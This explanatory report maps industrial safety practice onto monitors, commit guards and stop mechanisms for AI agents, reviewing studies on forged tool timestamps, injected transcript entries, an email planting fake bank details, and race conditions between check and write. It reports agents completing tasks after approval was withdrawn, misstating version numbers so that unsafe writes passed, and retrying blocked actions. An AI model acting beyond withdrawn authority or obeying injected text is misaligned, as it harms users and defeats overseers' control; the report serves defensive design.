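Most of these practices have a reasonable counterpart for an agent that manages files, snapshots and roles.

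| Plant practice | Fault it catches on the tank | Counterpart in the agent's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transmitter | The everyday gauge sticks | The monitor queries the reference tables itself, with its own read-only credentials |
| Range check | A level above the rim | An approval with an issue date in the future |
| Rate-of-change check | A jump of half a metre in a minute | The number of references to a file falls from 400 to 0 between two reads |
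| Live zero | A cut wire | Every query must also return a known test row, and a result without it is invalid |
| Quality flag | An old value still on display | Each value carries its source, the time of the data and an expiry time |
| Comparison of readings | A flat level while fuel flows in | The tables show no references, but an access log shows a job reading the file an hour ago |

The live zero is probably the most useful of these and the easiest to overlook. The monitor allows a deletion when its query finds no references, but a broken query also tends to find none. PostgreSQL, for example, can silently hide rows that an account lacks permission to see. If an administrator changes the monitor's permissions, every artifact may appear unused. A test row that the monitor must always find exposes this failure, provided that the same permission rules apply to the test row as to the real ones.

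The monitor should use its own credentials and write its own queries. If the agent runs the query, it can choose the wrong table or leave out part of the answer. The monitor also has to take the object it looks up from the pending call. If the agent describes artifact A but submits a command that deletes artifact B, the monitor has to look up B.

Timestamps need similar care because data can be older than the query that returns it. Companies often run a second copy of a database to spread the load, and if the copying process stops, the second database keeps returning old data. A monitor that stamps each answer with the current time makes that data look current, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield. The monitor should instead record when the source last updated the value, or how far the copy lags behind the original.

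The right expiry time for a reading depends on how fast the state can change. On the example tank, a reading one minute old is at most 4 cm too low, so an engineer can calculate when a reading is too old to use. But a new reference to a file can appear a millisecond after the monitor checks for references. No expiry time is short enough to rule that out, so the monitor must also check at the moment of the write. Expiry works better for state that changes on a schedule, such as the age of the last backup.

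Several agent designs attach this kind of information to every piece of evidence. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, ties each of the agent's claims to a source, a timestamp, an uncertainty bound and a record of any conflicting evidence. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which controls agents in companies, accepts a piece of evidence only after checking its quality, freshness and signature and looking for contradictions. The evidence must also be the type the rule requires, so several documents repeating a claim cannot replace a missing approval.

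Such checks still seem rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between sessions, found that hardly any work treats validation as a separate step before stored information is reused. It cites a benchmark in which agents frequently acted on obsolete memories. It also warns that an agent may save a record under a permission that someone later revokes, then use that record to justify an action long afterwards.

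### A forged time from a tool

Every freshness check depends on a clock, which is another source that someone may be able to manipulate. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) all accepted a forged time when a tool returned it. On the data platform, an approval that expired at noon would look valid again if a tool reported the time as 11:50.

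The experiment tested agents rather than separate monitors, and it checked whether a protection exists, so it does not estimate how often a real attack would succeed. But a monitor that gets the time through the agent has the same weakness. It can avoid this by reading its own system clock or the database server's. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design that gives agents signed passes for actions, lists trusted clocks among the conditions for its guarantee.

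Li and colleagues also added a forged entry to the saved transcript of a session. When they resumed the session, all three agents loaded the entry as a user message. History is one of the three kinds of state in the hazard matrix. This result is a good reason for a monitor to keep its own record of past actions, because if the monitor rebuilds the history from the agent's transcript, anyone who can edit that file can add a fake approval.

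### Ranking the sources

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in evidence should depend on its source, regardless of what the model writes about it. Its framework for judging actions that LLMs recommend in industrial plants distinguishes between plant channels, retrieved documents, information typed in by users, stale values and unsupported statements by the model. The release includes two example plants, both built by the same project, and no results for any model, so it offers a useful principle but no evidence that the principle works.

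A practical way to rank an agent monitor's sources is by who could have changed a value before the monitor received it. The ranking starts with the weakest source.

| Source | Who could have changed the value | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement, including its saved notes | The agent, and anyone whose text it has read | Deciding what to look up |
| Tool output containing outside text, such as an email or web page | Anyone who can write that text | Material to work on, with limits on what it can affect |
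| Output from a controlled system, copied from the agent's transcript | The agent, and anyone who can edit the transcript | A prompt for a fresh read |
| A named field in a trusted record, which the monitor captures as the tool returns it | People and programs with write access to the record | Filling in a recipient or an account number |
| The monitor's own authenticated read when it decides | The same people and programs, but the agent cannot choose the query or alter the answer | Conditions for actions that nobody can undo |

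A version number that the agent sends with its request belongs in the first row, although the database can compare it with the version number it has stored. Tool output is harder to place because one result may contain fields that belong in different rows. For example, the sender recorded by the mail server is much harder to forge than the text of the email, so a single "trusted" or "untrusted" label for each tool is too coarse.

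### ADMIT's evidence ledger

ADMIT, the method behind ADMITBench, applies this principle at run time through a running record of evidence called the ledger. In the version that Vyas and Mercangöz built for their simulated plant, the software around the model fills the ledger with current measurements, alarm and interlock states, pump conditions and recent trends. The agent cannot add its own conclusions as evidence. If it concludes that a pump has failed, the system treats that conclusion as an untrusted hypothesis.

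When the agent proposes a command, it submits a record that names the hazard and cites the evidence. The first gate checks that the record is complete. The second looks up each citation in the ledger and checks that it is the kind of evidence this command requires. For example, opening the blowdown valve, which releases gas from the reactor, requires evidence about pressure, and a statement by the model that the pressure is high does not count. Further gates check the hazard, the agent's authority and the operating procedure. If the proposal fails a gate, the agent receives the reason and may revise the proposal up to three times. After that, the system sends no new command.

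The results support keeping diagnoses out of the evidence. When the monitor first confirmed a fault in each of the 20 scenarios, a small model, GPT-5 nano, ranked a real fault first in 15 and among its top three guesses in all 20. That is good enough to decide where to look, but a safeguard that accepted the top guess as fact would have started from a wrong diagnosis in the other five.

The gates also seem to help weak models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest open model in the study, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without validation and in 7 with the gates. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, and the gates check authority and procedure as well as evidence, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the ledger. The ledger cannot correct a bad instrument. A biased transmitter is a legitimate source, so its reading can satisfy a citation unless another check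 detects the bias.

The ledger is hash-chained, meaning each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which uses the same technique for robots, notes that hash-chaining doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain. It proposes signing the latest code regularly or storing it with a separate trusted service. In a high-risk setting, this could be done after every privileged action.

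### Binding a value to a record and field

ADMIT checks the evidence for an action. An attacker may find it easier to change one detail of the action, such as the account that receives a payment, than to change the action itself. *Trident* (2026) gives an example in which a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to deal with it, including the invoice. Someone has added a line to the email saying that the bank details have changed. The agent should pay the caterer but should not send the money to the account in the email.

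Trident writes the payment rule before any model has read the email. The rule permits one payment of at most $5,000, to an account number taken from a vendor record on file. The agent then looks up the caterer's record, and the monitor copies the account number from it into the rule, along with the tool, record and field it came from. A payment to the account in the email fails because that number came from untrusted text. A genuine account number from an unrelated tool would also fail, because the rule accepts only a number from the specified record.

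The email can still affect the payment. No trusted record states the invoice amount, so it has to come from the email, and the rule can only cap it. An attacker could still inflate the bill, but only up to $5,000, or redirect the payment to one of the other two vendors on file. At a company with thousands of vendors, the attacker would have many more to choose from.

If the agent searches a mailbox for certain words, an attacker can choose which email comes back by writing one that matches the search. Trident therefore treats the sender's address as untrusted until the monitor has accounted for that influence, even if the mail server recorded the address accurately. At the start of a new task, Trident also treats anything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted. Otherwise an agent could copy an attacker's text into a company file during one task and read it back as trusted data in a later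 one.

In tests with four models on 45 tasks written for the study, Trident completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks while under attack, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the exceptions. The machine-checked proofs of its guarantees hold even if a model misbehaves, provided that tools report fields such as the sender correctly and the administrator has declared the right sources trusted.

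*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) applies a similar idea in a language for writing agent permissions. In its example, the agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. The rule takes her address from one field of one designated directory lookup, and the monitor compares the actual recipient with that stored address before the email goes out. If a later lookup returns the same address, the monitor keeps the stored one. If it returns a different or malformed address, the monitor discards the stored one and has no address to check a recipient against.

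The body of the email needs the same treatment, but checking only the last step in its history can miss an attack. The first rule requires the text to come from a function that removes confidential fields. An agent could still run an attacker's document through that function and send the result, which would pass. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore add a second rule, which requires the function's input to come from the original report.

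They also acknowledge a limit that applies to every design of this type. A compromised directory can return the wrong address, and the monitor will correctly follow its rule and send the report there. The trust label on a value records where it came from but does not prove that the content is right. These designs move the problem from every email an agent might read to a few records the company has to protect. That is a large improvement, but the company then needs to know who can edit those records, and the agent should not be among them.

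### When a value is missing or two values conflict

A monitor that rejects bad values will sometimes have no usable value to check an action against. It can then block the action, defer it or let it proceed.

When a value is missing or stale, monitors usually block the action. In the incident-response example of *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, the monitor blocked the destructive step both when the approval was missing and when it was stale, though each case was a single demonstration run. *ZeroGate* also requires that missing evidence never lead to execution. Blocking suits deletions, because the file is still there when the value returns. It is less suitable when doing nothing has consequences. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, the system sends no new command if it cannot admit one, but 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop when run without an agent. Blocking was acceptable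 there because the ordinary controllers and interlocks kept running.

Deferring means fetching the value again or passing the decision to someone who can settle it. Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor, so a model isn't penalized for declining to act. *Trident* sends some calls to the user and rejects others outright. For example, the user decides whether to approve a second payment to the caterer's real account, but *Trident* rejects a payment to the account in the email, so an attacker can't get that request in front of a tired reviewer. Automatic retries need a limit and a log, because a monitor that repeats a query until it works, without reporting the failures, is doing what the Buncefield supervisors did with the gauge.

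Proceeding is hard to defend for most actions, but a rule that always forbids it can do harm. Suppose the agent tries to revoke a role because someone has stolen the password, and the approval service is down. Blocking the change leaves the thief with access, whereas an administrator can restore a wrongly revoked role in seconds. Letting the agent proceed and alerting a person looks like the better default here.

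The default therefore belongs in the hazard matrix, next to each value. For the data platform, sensible defaults would be to block a deletion when the reference count is missing, to defer a promotion until the validation service responds, and to allow an urgent revocation. If two sources disagree about whether a file has references, the monitor should assume that it has. The agent should not influence any of these decisions. In ADMITBench, poor evidence can reduce an agent's authority, but the agent cannot gain authority by arguing that the situation requires it.

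### Whether two reads count as two sensors

A plant engineer could fairly object that the comparison row in the table of practices overstates the protection a second reading gives. Two level transmitters are separate devices, so a fault in one usually leaves the other working, but two calls to one API go through the same code, the same login and probably the same database. If that database has stopped updating, both calls return the same old value, and their agreement is no evidence that the value is current. The three Buncefield alarms also had a common cause of failure, because they all relied on one gauge and none sounded when it stuck.

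Reading the same source again can catch a brief glitch, such as an empty list after a timeout, but not much else. A useful comparison needs a value from a different source. For references to a file, the monitor can compare the reference table with the storage system's access log, which different software writes for a different purpose. The two may still share a data centre or an administrator, so they are less independent than they look, but a mistake in one does not automatically appear in the other.

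Some state, though, exists only as a record, so a second sensor would have nothing else to measure. Whether someone holds a database role, for example, depends only on the database's own permission table. Petrol in a tank is different because it has a level whether or not a gauge is working, so an engineer can add more instruments to measure it. For the database role, one good read of the table is enough, and effort is better spent on controlling who can write to it.

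Like a petrol gauge, a backup record describes something outside itself, so it can be wrong. The monitor can check that the backup file exists and has a plausible size, and an occasional trial restore will show whether the backup works. An approval record describes a decision that a person made, and anyone who can write to the approval table could add a false one. If approvers sign with their own keys, editing the table is not enough to forge an approval. The monitor would still need to check that the approval is current, because, as *ZeroGate* points out, a valid signature cannot establish that by itself.

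## Permissives: checking conditions at the moment an action takes effect

A plant controller can check a permissive and send the start command within a fraction of a second. In a tenth of a second, the level in the example tank rises by less than a tenth of a millimetre, so the reading is still good when the valve moves. An agent, however, may read that a snapshot has passed validation, then plan for several seconds or wait an hour for an approval before requesting the promotion. If the snapshot fails validation in the meantime, the promotion takes effect based on an outdated value.

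Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. It has long been known in operating systems, where a program checks that a file is safe to open and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first dedicated study of the problem in LLM agents and introduced a set of test tasks called TOCTOU-Bench. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted to the problem. It traces the problem to a broader design fault in which "authorization is checked once and trusted forever".

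TOCTOU-Bench has 66 banking, travel and office tasks, each with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relies on something an earlier call read. Lilienthal and Hong found these potential openings by labelling the tasks by hand, and did not test how often an attack would succeed. They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found at most a quarter of the risky sequences. Fusing two risky calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

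A shorter gap is still a gap. To close it, the check and the write have to be a single operation.

### Three commit guards

A commit guard is a check that runs as part of the write that makes an action take effect. In PostgreSQL, the monitor can send a conditional write that makes a snapshot official only if it has passed validation. The database evaluates the condition and makes the change in one step. If the condition is false, the database changes nothing and the monitor reports a block.

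The designer still has to choose the condition. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of guard:

- A global guard uses a shared counter that goes up with changes anywhere on the platform. It blocks the action if the counter has moved since the agent's read.
- A version guard uses a version number stored with each record. It blocks the action if that record's number has moved.
- A condition guard ignores whether anything has changed and evaluates the safety conditions again.

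Suppose the agent reads a snapshot at version 17. The snapshot has passed validation, it is not yet official, and policy allows promoting it. Before the agent's write takes effect, another program makes one of three changes.

| Change before the write | Is promotion still safe? | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, and the record moves to version 18 | No | Block | Block | Block |
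| An audit field is updated, and the record moves to version 18 | Yes | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring note is written elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Yes | Block | Allow | Allow |

All three guards stop the unsafe promotion. The version guard does not distinguish the failed validation from the audit update, because both change the version number from 17 to 18. The condition guard does distinguish them, but only because someone has specified that validation matters and the audit field does not.

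### What each guard blocked and let through

Zheng and colleagues built their sixteen operations on PostgreSQL and tested each in eleven situations: one with no change, five with a harmful change, and five with harmless counterparts to those changes. The harmful cases included an outdated read, a write that had succeeded although the agent received a timeout, and a withdrawn permission. A second program timed each change to fall in whatever gap the method left between check and write. With 20 repeats, this gave 3,520 decisions per method, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one, and 320 none. A separate checker then examined what the database had stored.

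| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes that caused a block | Safe completions, share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, then read, check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

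An unsafe rate of 45.5% means that all 1,600 harmful cases got through. The condition guard can't reach 100% safe completion because blocking a harmful action often leaves the task undone. The checker still counted 700 of the blocked cases as safe completions, because the other program had already produced a valid result. In the 1,920 decisions where the action was still safe, the condition guard completed it every time, the version guard a third of the time and the global guard a sixth of the time.

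The 80% depends on the test's design, because four in five of the harmless changes touched the record itself, and the version guard blocked the agent's action in exactly those cases. The guard would block far fewer actions needlessly on a platform where background jobs rarely touch the records an agent works on.

The lock scored highest because it makes the other program wait. If a snapshot is about to fail validation, the lock delays the failure until after the agent has promoted the snapshot. The promotion was safe when it happened, but someone still has to deal with an official snapshot that later failed validation.

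Reading again just before writing did no better than not checking, because the test forced the change into the gap between that read and the write. Zheng and colleagues also ran a more natural test, in which up to sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second at random times. In one of the busiest settings, where most changes were harmful, 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe. Reading again let through at most 0.2% in any setting. Reading again is therefore worthwhile protection against accidents when a system offers no conditional write, but weak protection against anyone who can time a change deliberately.

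False blocks increase with the amount of harmless activity. With sixteen programs running and 70% of their changes harmless, the condition guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the version guard and 3.5% for the global guard. The condition guard was also fast enough to be practical, with a median time of 0.19 milliseconds in the main test.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different prototype in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. Their example is an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. If the limit falls to £90 while the refund waits for approval, the refund is still allowed. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid, the refund has to stop. In their tests, a version check sent the agent back to replan after all 84,000 harmless changes, while a check of the conditions did so after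 none. Neither released an unsafe action. The 84,000 are repeats of six cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the result confirms the logic but is little evidence of how often such changes occur.

### A version number from the agent

A version guard must have the number of the version the agent saw. The easy design is to have the agent include it in its request, as clients of many web interfaces do. Alternatively, the runtime, which is the software around the model, can record the number when it serves the read. Zheng and colleagues compared the two designs by replaying 3,456 proposals from three small models through both guards. The guard that used the agent's number let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while the guard that used the runtime's record let through none.

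The failures happened when a model wrote a different version number from the one it had been shown. Suppose the snapshot is at version 17 and the model writes 18. Validation then fails, which moves the record to version 18. The guard compares 18 with 18, finds no change and allows the promotion.

All of the 4.9% came from Phi-4-mini, which misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals; 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, had no unsafe writes in this set. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, did about as badly as Phi-4-mini when tested separately, and its rate rose to 31.7% on a fresh set of proposals. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, stayed at or below 1.1%.

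A better model reduces the problem, but there is little reason to depend on the model, because the runtime already has the version number and can store it with almost no overhead. The fault is also easy to miss in testing. Neither guard made an error in the scripted trials, where a program always supplied the correct version.

### The cost of an incomplete condition

The condition guard's advantage depends on someone having written the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues removed or corrupted parts of the rules and reran the 1,600 harmful cases.

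| Defect in the rule | Unsafe writes, of 1,600 | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Policy condition missing | 320 | Every withdrawn permission |
| Policy read from an outdated cache | 320 | Every withdrawn permission |
| Operation's own condition missing | 260 | Outdated reads, on 13 of the 16 operations |
| "Not already done" check missing | 160 | Repeats of actions that had already taken effect |
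| Integrity check missing | 0 | Nothing, because the "not already done" check caught these cases |
| Integrity and "not already done" checks both missing | 240 | The same repeats, plus actions that had partly succeeded |
| Conditions evaluated on the wrong record | 580 | Outdated reads and every withdrawn permission |

A condition that reads the wrong data can be as bad as no condition, and is harder to notice because the rule looks complete. A tester who removed one condition at a time would conclude that the integrity check did nothing and might delete it. The resulting gap would appear only when someone later weakened the "not already done" check.

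Lyu and colleagues measured a similar effect by randomly deleting the recorded link between an action and the one fact that made it unsafe. When they deleted 1%, 5% and 10% of the links, unsafe approvals appeared in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe trials, because nothing else in their design compensated for a missing link.

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the rules didn't cover, and the condition guard blocked none of them. Three are described above (a new reference, an expired approval and a newer official snapshot). The other two were a credential change that started while another was in progress and a job that grew after its pool had run out of quota.

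The cruder guards did better here. The version guard blocked three of the five, although it had no rule about any of them, because the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the credential change all changed the version of the record concerned. It missed the new reference and the exhausted quota because they were in other tables, and the global guard missed them because its counter did not cover those tables.

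This result supports using version guards for some actions. They block many harmless actions, but they also catch unlisted hazards that change the record. The extra false blocks may be acceptable when the action is an irreversible deletion and the rules are little tested. For a routine action with well-understood conditions, the condition guard is the better choice.

### Conditions that depend on other records

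One possible repair for the deletion hazard is to add the missing condition, so that the guard also requires the reference table to contain no reference to the artifact. Zheng and colleagues tested this guard and then a version with a lock, running 100 trials for each combination below.

| Deletion rule | Unsafe deletions when the new reference was already saved | Unsafe deletions when a job was still saving the reference |
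|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the artifact's own record | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The same, plus a search of the reference table | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Lock the artifact, then search the reference table | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The search fails in the overlapping case because, under PostgreSQL's default settings, each statement reads a snapshot of the data taken when the statement starts. That snapshot doesn't include a reference that a job has added but not yet committed. The deletion waits for the job to release the artifact's record, but then goes ahead based on its old search.

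With the lock, the deletion waits for the artifact's record before starting a new statement to search for references. By then the job has committed, so the search finds the reference. The lock raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. It is harder to ensure that every program that adds a reference takes the same lock, and a single older script that skips it would bring the hazard back.

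Some conditions depend on a total that many records share. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily budget. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. Both checks read 9 credits spent, so both transfers go through and the team's spending reaches 11. A version guard on the accounts can't catch this, because neither transfer touches the other's account. In a larger test, 256 transfers were attempted against a budget with room for 50. Ordinary checks before the write let through about 79 on average. When the software locked the team's budget from the check to the write, exactly 50 went through.

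Locking only the affected budget also lets other teams keep working. When each protected operation took 10 milliseconds, Peng and Wu's prototype completed 86.4 operations a second, compared with 52.7 for a single lock on everything.

### Approvals held in another system

A database can lock its own tables but not a record in a separate approval service. In one arm of the PostgreSQL test, Zheng and colleagues checked permission in a separate step, then used a conditional write to check everything else. Every permission withdrawn between the two steps led to an unsafe write, and these writes made up 9.1% of all decisions. Lyu and colleagues found the same problem with a refund limit stored outside the order. A guard that checked only the order's version let the refund through in all 100 repeats, while one that also checked the limit's version in the same transaction stopped it every time.

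*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the result through a release service. In twelve runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the owner silently withdrew approval before publication. All twelve releases still reached production, because the service checked that the repository was unchanged but did not check the approval. When the service checked the approval as part of the publication step, no releases reached production.

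Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about actions that went beyond their approval in three agent products. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product had run something different from what the person approved. A guard therefore has to check both that the approval is still valid and that the action is exactly the one approved.

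A guard can check every condition and still wrongly allow an action if different approvals satisfy different conditions. Santos-Grueiro describes a ticket at version 7 with one approval. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves the new version and then revokes that approval, but the first approval is still live. A guard that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 finds both, although nobody currently approves a change to version 8. The guard has to require a single approval that meets all the conditions.

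If the approval has to stay in another system, that system can issue a pass for one exact action, valid once and for a short time. The database then marks the pass as used in the same operation as the write. This leaves a small gap, because an unused pass still works until it expires, even if the owner revokes the approval behind it. The expiry time limits this exposure, and a designer can set it based on how much harm the action could do after the approval is revoked.

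Conditions are harder to enforce when an action must wait for a person's approval. If the monitor rechecks the budget after a manager approves a transfer, it prevents overspending but may have to reject the approved transfer. In Peng and Wu's tests, other transfers drew on the same budget during the wait, and the recheck blocked every transfer that had been waiting for approval. Reserving the money when the request went to the manager let all of them go through, but the monitor rejected competing transfers in the meantime.

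### Actions with no commit point

A browser has no equivalent of a conditional write. An agent shopping on someone else's website reads the page, takes several seconds to choose an action, and then clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed during that interval, and all ten acted on an outdated reading of the page in at least some cases. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. It read a price of $500 and bought the ticket after the price had risen to $700.

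Agents that clicked on a named page element usually avoided errors caused by a pop-up or a shifted button, but agents that clicked on screen coordinates did not. Neither approach helped when the ticket price changed, because the button stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page while the agent plans and cancels the click if it finds any. It prevented every failure in 14 test cases, each run ten times. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of planning before. Like a global guard, the monitor can also cancel a harmless click, for example when an advertisement refreshes.

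The remaining gap can't be closed from outside the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a precondition, which would be a commit guard for web pages. Until browsers support this, an agent that buys things is safer using an interface where the seller's system enforces a maximum price.

### What the agent does after a block

After a commit guard stops a write, the agent has to decide what to do next. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested retried far less often when the notice named the failed condition. Two intermediate notices help explain the drop in retries.

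| Content of the notice | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Supplying current data cut retries by about 21 percentage points, and so did explaining that a safety condition had failed. Naming the condition cut them by another 3.6 points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Ordinary programs usually respond to a version conflict by rereading the record and retrying, so a notice about versions may well suggest that a retry is the right response.

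The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When they were given current data but told only that the version had changed, Llama-3.2-3B retried 86.7% of the time and Qwen3-4B 1.2%. A good notice is easy to add and leaves the guard fewer actions to block, but the guard has to work whatever the agent does.

### Scripted changes and small models

Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so their percentages should not be read as forecasts for a working platform. They also developed the guard and the independent checker for the same tasks. The two encode nearly the same requirements, so an error common to both would not show up in the results.

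The models were open and ran on local hardware, and most were small. This matters little for the comparison between guards, because the database determines the outcome once a request arrives. It matters much more for the misstated version numbers and the retries, which depend on the model's behaviour.

Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that stronger models still need a guard. The prompt told each agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. When not told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of the 22 runs that the provider's safety filter did not refuse. In many of these runs the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change, so the result partly reflects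 missing information. But GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of the 14 cases where its ordinary tools would have revealed the change.

A timely notice cut unauthorized completions to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other two models. A tool for looking up the current status helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and went ahead without authority in 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12 and went ahead without authority in 22.

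## Trips, resets and bypasses: stopping a running agent

A commit guard stops one write and leaves the agent running. That isn't enough when many writes each pass their own check but together cause harm. Suppose an agent on the data platform is deleting old files, and a search error makes it include an archive that the finance team opens once a year. No job refers to the files and each has a backup, so the guard correctly allows every deletion. The hazard is the number of deletions, so the monitor has to respond with a trip, which stops the whole run.

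### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time from the start of a hazard until it causes harm, if no safeguard acts. On the example tank, suppose the hazard starts when the level passes the alarm point at 19.72 m with the inlet still open. The rim is 28 cm higher and the level rises 4 cm a minute, so the process safety time is seven minutes. The operator's response to the alarm takes up the first five minutes, which leaves two for the trip.

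In that time the sensor must register the level, the logic solver must process the reading, and the valve must close. Engineers add up the longest time each step could take and compare the total with the time available. A common rule of thumb is to use no more than half the available time, but PSLG's bare-minimum example uses all of it. To follow the rule, a designer could lower the trip point to 19.84 m, which would leave four minutes for a two-minute response. The designer would also have to lower the alarm point, or the operator would have three minutes instead of five.

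The same calculation applies to the agent. Suppose staff can restore 100 files from backup before the loss disrupts anyone's work, and the agent deletes five files a second. The process safety time is then 20 seconds. The monitor reads the database's log every two seconds and trips when a run has deleted 20 files within a minute.

| Step | Longest time | Files deleted meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The run reaches the limit of 20 | 4 s | 20 |
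| The monitor next reads the log | 2 s | 10 |
| The monitor applies the rule and orders a stop | 0.2 s | 1 |
| The database cuts off the agent's account | 0.8 s | 4 |
| The database finishes deletions it has already accepted | 2 s | 10 |
| Total | 9 s | 45 |

The total is just under half of the 20 seconds. It includes the last row, even though the agent has stopped by then, because cutting off the account doesn't recall requests already in a queue. The total holds only if no single command deletes a thousand files, so the monitor also needs a fixed cap on files per command.

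If every deletion passes through one gateway, the gateway can count them and refuse the twenty-first immediately. A trip is for cases where that isn't possible, for example because the agent's scripts reach the database by another route, or because the evidence of trouble arrives after the action. A trip can't help with an action that does all its harm at once, such as an email to the wrong person, because the process safety time is practically zero. Only a permissive can prevent that kind of harm.

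### A halt time of 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping model jobs across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, other models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job, which matches the distinction between an alarm and a trip in an industrial plant. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

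Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agent can do in that time. If cutting off the agent in the example took 35 seconds instead of 0.8, the agent would delete 175 files during that step and 216 in total, more than twice what staff can restore. The designer could slow the agent to one deletion a second, which would raise the process safety time to 100 seconds and reduce the total to 59 files. Also cutting the trip limit from 20 files to 10 would reduce the total to 49. A rate limit slows the agent's deletions as a narrower inlet pipe slows the filling of the tank, and it is often cheaper than a faster trip.

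The 35 seconds also cover only the model's output. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files in a loop, the script can keep running after the model has stopped. The script needs a separate stop, with its own allowance in the time budget.

### What the safe state is

The tank's valve fails closed, so engineers can trip it by cutting the power, which they call de-energising to trip. The advantage of this method is that a broken cable also closes the valve. Control Room works on the same principle, since OpenAI built it to stop model output if the system itself goes down.

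For a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, the safe response may be a controlled, task-dependent move to a less dangerous condition, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls a minimum-risk transition. An agent in the middle of a migration can be in a similar position. Suppose it is moving a dataset to new storage. It grants a temporary role to a copying program, copies the files, redirects forty jobs to the copies one at a time, deletes the originals and revokes the role.

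A halt during the copying does little harm, because every job still uses the original files. But a halt after the twentieth job has moved leaves half the jobs reading and writing the new files and the other half using the old ones. The two sets of files diverge further every hour until someone steps in. The temporary role also stays active, because the step that revokes it never ran.

| Response | What it does | Where it works | How it can fail |
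|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Refuses every further action | Reading, copying, and anything inside one database transaction | Leaves a multi-step job half done |
| Finish the current transaction | Lets one short unit of work end, then halts | Redirecting a job, when the job's settings must change together | The transaction may itself be the hazard, or may never end |
| Compensating steps | Runs prepared actions that undo or repair earlier ones | Redirecting the moved jobs to the originals and revoking the role | Someone may have changed the data since |
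| Revoke credentials | Removes the agent's access everywhere it uses them | A hijacked agent, or one with scripts still running | Open connections may survive, and the repair may need the same access |

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the monitor halts the agent in the middle of a transaction, the database undoes the changes already made, so an immediate halt is safe at that level. A halt between transactions can leave only some of the forty redirections done, because the database has no record that they belong together.
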